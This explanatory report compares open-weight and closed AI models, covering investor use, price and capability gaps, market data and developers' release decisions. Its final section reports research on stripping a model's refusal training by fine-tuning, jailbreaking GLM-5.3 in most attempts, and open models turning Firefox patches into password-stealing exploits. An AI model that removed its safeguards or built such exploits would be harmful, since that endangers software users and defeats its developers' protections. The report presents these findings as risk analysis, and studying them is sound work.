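# Open-weight versus closed AI models: the policy debate over releasing weights, and the effect on what investors find out

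## What does it mean to release a model's weights, and why would investors care?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Its developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies, publish theirs. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and OpenAI has done both. Developers, governments and researchers have argued over the choice since 2019, mainly about misuse, competition and national security. It also matters to investors, because they use these models to study companies and many own shares in the firms that build the models or supply the chips.

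### Weights, training and use

To train a model, a developer runs code on specialised chips. The code processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. The weights are then fixed. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, compare the code that defines a model's structure to a building's blueprint, and the weights to the furniture that determines how people use the building. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts its newest model, from October 2026, in the class of 3 trillion weights, which would take up about three terabytes at one byte each.

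Running a finished model is called inference. The user's question first passes through any filters the operator has added, a program combines it with the weights to produce an answer, and the operator's system usually logs the exchange. Inference doesn't require the training data or the training code, so anyone with the weights, a program to run them and enough hardware can use the model. This is why the policy debate centres on weights and much less on the other ingredients.

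Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change what it does. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers reach the model through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets their own software send requests to the developer's machines.

### One annual report, analysed twice

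Suppose an analyst at a small fund wants to know whether a retailer's annual report contains signs that lease costs will reduce future profits. The report is about 150,000 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments providers use to meter text.

The analyst could rent a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In October 2026 it cost $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Processing the report would cost 30 cents, and a 3,000-token answer another 3 cents. The report and the analyst's question would both go to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI sets the price and decides which version of the model answers. When it first offered an API, it told customers that it was constantly upgrading the technology (OpenAI 2020), so the same question may get a different answer some months later. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a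 model through the API, on the developer's terms. OpenAI can also end the analyst's access. In 2020 it reviewed every proposed application before launch and cut off uses that it judged harmful.

Alternatively, the analyst could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot put on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. If the fund runs the model on its own machines, Moonshot never receives the query. The fund pays no fee per question, but it has to pay for chips, electricity and someone to maintain the system. It can fine-tune the model on its own past research notes, or keep it unchanged for years and rerun old questions on it. Nobody outside the fund can switch the model off. Hugging Face could delete its copy, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),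 a review written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, explains that no one can recall the copies people have already made. This also makes flaws harder to fix. A closed developer can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while Moonshot can only publish a new version and hope that users adopt it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. This somewhat overstates the control a small fund would have over a three-terabyte model. The fund would probably have to rent chips from a cloud company, pay that company's prices, and let its machines hold the query. Smaller open-weight models avoid this problem because they can run on a user's own hardware. In November 2026, Willison ran a 27-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on a laptop.

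Moonshot also sells Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API, and did so for nearly two weeks before it published the weights. A fund that uses this API gives up most of what distinguishes an open-weight model, since Moonshot receives its queries and sets the price. But if Moonshot raises the price or closes the account, the fund can still use the same model through another host or run it in-house. Much of what people say about open weights and privacy is therefore about where a model runs, since releasing the weights only makes it possible to run the model privately.

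### Between fully open and fully closed

Developers have more than two options. The levels in this table follow Bengio and colleagues, who count the first four as closed.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model in a particular app | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
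| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also inspect and rerun the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

Even seven levels are a simplification, because a developer can open or close each component of an AI system to a different degree. Nobel and colleagues identify eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that the operator adds to each query), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts but withholds the weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that permits almost any use, but kept the training data and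 training code private. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten leading systems and found that six had downloadable weights. Only one of the six, Nvidia's Nemotron, came with its training code and part of its data. Ongoing audit logs and performance records were private for all ten systems.

Licences can also restrict how published weights are used. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission from Meta, and everyone else must follow a list of prohibited uses. No investment fund will come near 700 million users, so its lawyers would want to check the list of prohibited uses.

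"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, at least to the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that sets the standard for open-source software. It requires that people be able to use, study, modify and share an open-source system without asking permission. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the weights, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and all the training data they may legally share, and to describe the rest of the data in detail. Some critics wanted developers to release all the data, with no exceptions. The Initiative replied that this would rule out open-source AI in fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing patient records. Its volunteers found that OLMo and Pythia, two research models, met the definition, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not.

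Governments and newspapers mostly ignore the distinction between open source and open weights. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that in AI "open source" "primarily refers to 'open weights'", and Nobel and colleagues find that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 also equates the two. The missing training data creates a practical problem for investors. Suppose a fund tests a model on a retailer's 2019 report to find out whether the model would have spotted trouble. Even with the weights downloaded, the fund cannot rule out that the training text included news of what happened to the retailer in 2020.

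### How developers came to choose

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code, and it later released the weights of its first language model, GPT-1 (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). It hesitated with GPT-2 in 2019 because the model could write coherent paragraphs and might be used for phishing emails or disinformation. OpenAI therefore released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version with 124 million weights in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

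The pauses gave outsiders time to run tests. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse. By August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 independently, so further delay could achieve less.

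OpenAI did not repeat the exercise with GPT-3, which it offered only through an API when it launched the service in June 2020. It gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, most small firms could not afford to run so large a model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by withdrawing access. It is hard to tell from outside how much each reason mattered. Björkegren notes that, according to some observers, the turn to secrecy came as models became commercially useful. But the safety reason did have substance. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have cut off the hackers' access if they had been running downloaded copies on their own hardware.

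Much of the industry followed OpenAI in keeping weights closed. Then, on February 24, 2023, Meta announced Llama and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. Someone leaked them on March 3. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but on July 18 it published the weights of Llama 2 for general download. Other developers built many variants of the Llama models, and the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight models of their own.

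In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on several benchmarks. That August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had explained the plan in April in a statement that Willison reproduced. He said customers wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. An investment fund might want open weights for the same reasons.

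By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and the lead was passing from one Chinese company to another. In July Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model in the world. *Better than DeepSeek* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Xiaomi, better known for phones and electric cars, took first place among open-weight models in September. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October and came close to the best closed models on general tests. Moonshot advertises it partly for financial research.

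### What investors find out

Before trading, an investor can decide to spend money or effort learning more about an asset, which economists call information acquisition. The retailer's annual report is public, but it does not state that lease costs will reduce profits in two years. An analyst who works this out gives the fund private information, which is knowledge about the shares that is not in the public record. The fund sells, which lowers the price a little, and people who never opened the report can then infer from the price that something may be wrong. Price informativeness is how much people can learn about an asset's future payoff from its price.

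A model that does the analysis for 33 cents makes such conclusions cheap. Investors may learn more as a result, and prices may reveal more. But a conclusion that every fund can buy for 33 cents is soon reflected in the price and no longer earns anyone a profit, so funds may look for other information or stop looking. How much investors learn from the price also depends on what they can work out themselves. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) contains a worked example in which prices come to respond more strongly to the part of a company's value that capable investors can already work out, and less strongly to the rest. Investors without that ability then learn more from the price than before, while those who have it learn less.

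The analyst's two options differ in ways that could affect what investors find out. The question about leases hints at what the fund may be about to trade, and using a rented model means sending that question outside the fund. A fund that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own notes may also reach conclusions that users of a shared closed model do not. But a large fund can hire engineers to do this and a small one may be unable to, so free weights do not guarantee equal access. These differences are reasons to expect some effect, but they do not establish its size or direction. There appears to be no published study that directly compares how investors gather information under open and closed release. Most of the available evidence concerns access to AI tools in general.

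The release of a model's weights is also news to investors about AI companies. A capable model that anyone can download may limit what closed developers can charge, and it may increase demand for the chips that run it. Investors therefore revise their estimates of what those companies are worth, even if they never use the model. Björkegren compared market movements around 23 open and 24 closed releases and found that long-term US bond yields tended to rise around the open ones and fall around the closed ones. Whatever the explanation, this result measures how markets reacted to the announcements. It doesn't show whether any analyst used a downloaded model to read a retailer's accounts more closely, and a large price movement on the day of a release doesn't mean that prices in general have become more informative.

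## How do open and closed models compare in ability, price and use?

The best open-weight models are roughly three to five months behind the best closed models on general tests, and they usually cost less to use. But in mid-2025, closed models handled about four-fifths of the traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace economists have studied most closely. By mid-2026, open models handled more traffic there than closed models did.

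### How far behind are open models?

The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

An open model's lag is usually measured as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score or a higher one, as yaroslavvb explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiles from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so the lag was at least 153 days, or about five months.

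When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model on Epoch AI's index was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, about six points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI reports that the gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points, or four months, over the first five months of 2026. That is slightly wider than the 7 points, or three months, it estimated in October 2025.

I would be careful with the conversion from points to months.

 

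Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which are 8 points apart. Four months is therefore at the low end of what Epoch's data could support. Individual scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had matched it more than eight months earlier, and if it is at the top, no closed model on the index had matched it yet.

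The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* drew a trend line through scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular composite of about ten tests. The line reached a lag of zero on 3 December, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin had doubted the forecast from the start because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Much of the open models' progress in catching up had been in coding. Lambert's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) objects to summarising the gap in a single number because that hides which abilities open models have matched. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, and at six to seven months in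 cybersecurity.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR, and finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The longest tasks closed models can complete double in length every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Working through a single annual report probably falls in that range. All these estimates cover only released models, so open models are probably further behind the closed labs' best internal models.

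### What buyers paid and chose in 2025

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected daily data on OpenRouter's traffic and prices from May to September 2025 and matched the models to their benchmark scores. The platform handled roughly 1% of the market for model access through APIs. Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

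The average price that summer, weighted by use, was 23 cents per million input tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed models, which made open models 87% cheaper. At those prices, the analyst's 150,000-token annual report would cost about 3 cents to process with an open model and 28 cents with a closed one. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the difference to competition. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, and 16 companies on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but they all charged the same price.

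On average, the open models people used scored 89.6% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On other tests the ratio ranged from 83% for coding to 97% for users' ratings of conversations. The gap may be larger in practice than it sounds. If a closed model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, an open model scoring 90% as high gets 72 right, so it makes 28 mistakes instead of 20. An investor who has to check every answer may care more about the number of mistakes than the ratio of scores.

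Nagle and Yue also measured how long open models took to match the best closed model on GPQA. The average fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025. The data ended in September 2025, so the last figure may be too low if open models had not yet matched some of the closed models from early that year. Epoch's later estimates don't suggest that the lag kept shrinking.

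Although open models were cheaper, closed models processed about 80% of tokens and took 96% of revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, and DeepSeek's brought in $76,000. In a regression, Nagle and Yue found that open models received 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. This doesn't prove that openness put buyers off, because the regression leaves out brand, reliability and many other differences. The result is also not statistically significant in the versions that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models.

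### Would switching save $25 billion?

Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 0.67 on GPQA and cost $2.00 per million tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 and cost 18 cents. Where they found such a model, they assumed all of the closed model's traffic would move to it and calculated the savings by multiplying the tokens by the difference in price. Across four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the eligible open models, the savings ranged from 57% to 80% of spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%.

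Nagle and Yue then applied the median to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion. This number is much less certain than the percentage. They started from estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which they interpreted as $3.5 billion of spending in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. For the second half, they assumed that spending would grow exponentially, at a rate of tenfold a year, which adds $26.7 billion. Their appendix also gives totals for slower growth.

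*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same Menlo figures differently, as spending that stood at $3.5 billion when 2025 began and had reached $8.4 billion halfway through the year. If these are annual rates, the market was far smaller. The last row of the table shows what that reading would imply if the same growth had continued to December.

| Assumption about the 2025 market | Market size | Saving at 70.6% |
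|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth (Nagle and Yue's choice) | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Power-law growth | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Linear growth | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Menlo's figures as annual rates | about $9.5 billion | about $6.7 billion |

The linear version implies negative spending in early 2024, so it can't be right for the whole period. Nagle and Yue also estimated the market from Google's token counts and from OpenAI's API revenue, and got larger figures of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. They call all of these order-of-magnitude estimates.

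The percentage relies on three questionable assumptions: that an open model with a higher benchmark score would do the buyer's job better, that switching is free, and that hosts could take on most of the closed models' traffic without raising prices. It is also based on list prices, although many providers give discounts on text that a customer sends repeatedly. Some of the saving doesn't require open models, since Nagle and Yue note that newer, cheaper closed models could also have replaced some of the expensive ones.

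They argue that their estimate is conservative in one respect, because people who use OpenRouter are unusually willing to try different models. That seems plausible, but it would make the estimate too low only if other buyers had equally good open alternatives for their work. A bank with strict rules on suppliers may not have them. The $25 billion is best read as the value buyers appeared to place on everything other than price and test scores, plus whatever they lost through inattention.

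### How demand responds to price and ability

Demirer and colleagues also used OpenRouter data, along with records of companies' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that open models were 87% to 90% cheaper than closed models with equal benchmark scores. Buyers switched quickly when better models appeared. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, and none of them had existed in February.

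Much of this movement was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models lost little. Most traffic went to models well below the frontier, so many buyers evidently didn't think the best model was worth its price. On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their traffic to one.

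By the paper's estimate, a host that lowered its price by 1% gained about 1.1% more traffic. The estimate compares hosts of the same open model, so it doesn't measure how many customers would leave a closed model if open ones became cheaper. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the gain may not come from customers' decisions.

According to Demirer and colleagues, open models' share of traffic rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as xAI's closed model Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. Nagle and Yue, who studied the same platform, never found a share above about 30% that summer. The two teams may have treated free requests differently, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on any exact share.

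The 80% figure is out of date for OpenRouter. In June 2026, Tunguz, a technology investor, found that open models accounted for 69% of the traffic he could classify. NeuronFeed, reporting Mozilla's findings, says that the seven most-used models on the platform all had open weights. The 69% is a share of tokens, and tokens from open models are cheaper, so at the average prices of summer 2025 it would amount to only about 22% of spending. Large companies also often buy directly from developers of closed models, and that traffic does not appear on OpenRouter.

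Buyers now save much less by choosing the best open models than by choosing older or smaller ones. In the 2026 version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still estimate that open models are about 90% cheaper than closed models of comparable ability. But Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model, and Tunguz calculated in July that the median open frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2.

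### Why buyers stay with closed models

Switching models takes work because companies adjust their prompts and software to suit one model, and these can stop working with a replacement, even one that scores higher on tests. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle told Eastwood that the $25 billion figure leaves out these costs, and that switching may be expensive in the short run even where it saves money later.

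For a small fund, the saving from open models may not justify the work of switching. At the average prices of 2025, a fund that analyses 300 annual reports a month, or 45 million tokens, would pay about $84 a month for input with closed models and $10 with open ones. A day of an engineer's time to make the switch would cost more than the fund would save in several months. A company that processes billions of tokens a day has a much stronger reason to switch.

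Buyers also pay to have a provider they can hold responsible. An established provider offers support and a contract, and a manager who chooses a well-known supplier is less likely to be blamed if something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue also list some misunderstandings, such as the belief that using an open model exposes a company's data to the public.

Hardware is another obstacle for a buyer who wants to run a large model in-house. Kimi K3 needs many times the memory of any single AI chip, so the buyer needs a cluster of chips and pays for them even when they sit idle. A hosting company can spread that cost over many customers. The buyer also has to do the integration, debugging and maintenance that a closed provider would handle. Smaller models are easier to run. Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less, which may be good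 enough for routine reading of company reports.

### Why a developer would give weights away

Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and a developer that publishes the weights lets other companies sell access to the model. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) models the decision to publish as a choice between revenue now and faster improvement later. An open developer gives up much of the API income that a closed one earns, but outsiders find better ways to train, adapt and run the model, and the developer can use these improvements in its own products.

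In this economic model, companies that own some, but not most, of the products that could use an AI model gain the most from opening it. A company with few such products gains little from a better model, so it prefers to keep the model closed and collect fees. A company that owns most of them gains a lot from improvements, but its own researchers would make most of those improvements anyway. The developer's lead also matters, because customers will pay more for a closed model when the best free alternative is much worse.

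Habibi's data on past releases fit the second prediction. A model that scored 10 points higher than the best existing open model, on a 100-point scale, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Large technology companies were more likely to open their models than other businesses were. Habibi also found that researchers who worked on language models became more active after Meta released Llama. This supports the idea that outsiders contribute something, but it doesn't show that Meta gained enough to cover its costs.

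In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face to try to measure what developers gain and lose by making their models open. They assume that each developer first chooses how open to make its model. Software makers then choose which model to build on, and they pick model j with probability exp(D_j) / (1 + Σ exp(D_k)), where D_j depends on the model's quality, openness, price and other features. The more they build on a model, the more its developer learns for the next one, which then attracts more users. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and they take these later gains to cover the rest.

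This last step is weaker than it sounds. The paper sets the costs so that the model reproduces the choices developers made, then infers the long-run benefits by assuming those choices were profitable. The calculation would therefore count a long-run benefit even if a company opened its weights to win prestige, recruit researchers or hurt a rival, or if the decision was a mistake.

OpenAI's behaviour fits Habibi's account well. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 141 on Epoch's index. An open Qwen model from July scored 146, so OpenAI had no lead to protect by keeping gpt-oss-120b closed. Two days after publishing it, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, and kept that model closed.

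Meta has both released and withheld the weights of its models. It has many products that can use a better model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2023 that he didn't expect Llama to earn much in the near term. But in April 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark only through an API, when it scored 155 on Epoch's index and Moonshot's best open model scored 152 or less. In August, after Moonshot had released the stronger Kimi K3, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer and said it would do the same for its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2 (Lv, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, 2026). The timing fits the idea that secrecy becomes less valuable as a company's lead shrinks, although one company's decisions can't establish the cause.

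Alibaba had long published smaller Qwen models but kept its top Max models closed until that same month, when it released the weights of one. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it can earn money from customers who rent its machines to run a free model.

Habibi's model predicts that DeepSeek and Moonshot would keep their models closed and collect fees, because they have few other products, yet both publish their best models. Moonshot does keep some of the fees, since it was the only seller of Kimi K3.1 Pro until it published the weights. Free weights may also attract users who would never have opened an account with a little-known developer.

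## Does releasing weights make serious misuse more likely?

Publishing the weights of a highly capable model probably makes serious cyberattacks more likely. The best open models can now attack simulated company networks on their own, they rarely refuse, and nobody can withdraw them. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. The most detailed public test found that OpenAI's gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, but OpenAI ran that test in 2025 and models have improved a lot since. Nobody has measured how much harm open models have caused.

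### What a developer gives up

A developer can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release, because nobody can recall published weights. However, Bengio and colleagues consider deleting weights from hosting sites a significant barrier for many casual users.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used further training to do this to OpenAI's own gpt-oss before its release. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and still did well on ordinary tests. Some models resist thousands of steps of such training, but that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

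Most people lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but one skilled team can publish an altered copy for everyone else to use, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework together. It adds that safeguards can also weaken by accident when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

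The developer of an open model also can't watch for attackers and ban them, the way OpenAI banned the state-backed hackers who used its closed models. But few attackers own enough chips to run the largest open models, so most would have to rent computing power, and a cloud or hosting company might notice what they are doing. If many companies build products on one open model, its flaws can spread to those products, and each company has to install any corrected version itself.

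Closed models don't offer complete protection either. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to get past AI systems' safeguards still often succeed. Attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They could also steal a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A theft would give the model to one group, at least at first, rather than to everyone, as a release does.

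The difference in protection can be large. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

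### Harm compared with what?

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. This risk can be small even when the model helps attackers, if they already have tools that are just as good.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to estimate whether releasing weights adds to the risk of misuse. An analyst should name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies against this list and found six incomplete.

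Much of the disagreement is about what attackers could use if a model's weights weren't released. A new open model adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse if an equally good open model already exists, but it may add a lot if the only alternative is a closed model that blocks the attacker's requests.

Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose every developer releases a model only if it scores at most four points higher than the best existing open model on a test of dangerous skills. Ten releases could then raise the score by 40 points with every developer following the rule. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation, and Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider total risk as well as marginal risk.

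### Turning software fixes into attacks

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers using automated tools to find software flaws. Attackers had used other such tools for years, there was no evidence that they had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. But Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models did add significant risk of fake sexual images of real people, a harm that was already documented.

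Open models are now much better at hacking. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), who work with Epoch AI, studied the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. During this time, an attacker can read the fix and work out what was wrong with the old version. They found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do this on its own for six recent releases of Firefox. The resulting attacks could read files and steal saved passwords from a person who merely opened a web page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

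Skilled hackers could already exploit the patch gap before GLM-5.3 existed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers working without advanced models can find many of the bugs those models find. The best closed models could probably carry out the Firefox attack too, but their developers can filter requests and ban accounts. With GLM-5.3, an attacker with $1,000 may no longer need a specialist or a closed developer's permission. This was an experiment, so it doesn't show how many criminals would do the same.

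Open models also help defenders. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source software developers should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. A team without access to a restricted closed model can run GLM-5.3 on its own systems to look for weaknesses in them.

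The Firefox case weakens this argument because Mozilla had already found and fixed the flaws. A better tool for finding them would not have protected Firefox's users, who needed the updates sooner. The low estimate from 2024 also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in AI would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, and both assumptions are now less safe.

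There is less evidence about real attacks. In October 2026, so many people reported critical software flaws that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But a reported flaw is not an attack, and Lambert thinks security teams' heavy workload may be a sign that the system is working.

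*Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The finding is weak evidence of safety, because the open models of that time were less capable and much of what is known about AI-assisted attacks comes from AI companies' own security teams, who can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

### How much time do defenders have?

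The best open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others needing more than ten years' experience in security. It also had each model attempt an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines ten times. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

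The table also includes a newer result from December.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Three harder networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months to its launch, 5 to its weights |

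AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the network results less than the short-task results because it has fewer networks to test on. The four-to-seven-month range also applies only to the best open models. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and wasn't the best of its time.

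Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Because GLM-5.3 is a newer model, this estimate makes it less certain that the gap is closing.

The low price of running open models is another reason for concern. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's simulated network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack. But an attacker might try to get the most out of the open models, which AISI didn't do.

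In July, open models were still clearly weaker in long attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed model finished it seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

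Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the difference more to reliability over a long operation than to knowledge of security. If that is right, open models may catch up as developers improve them for ordinary long tasks, even if nobody trains them to hack.

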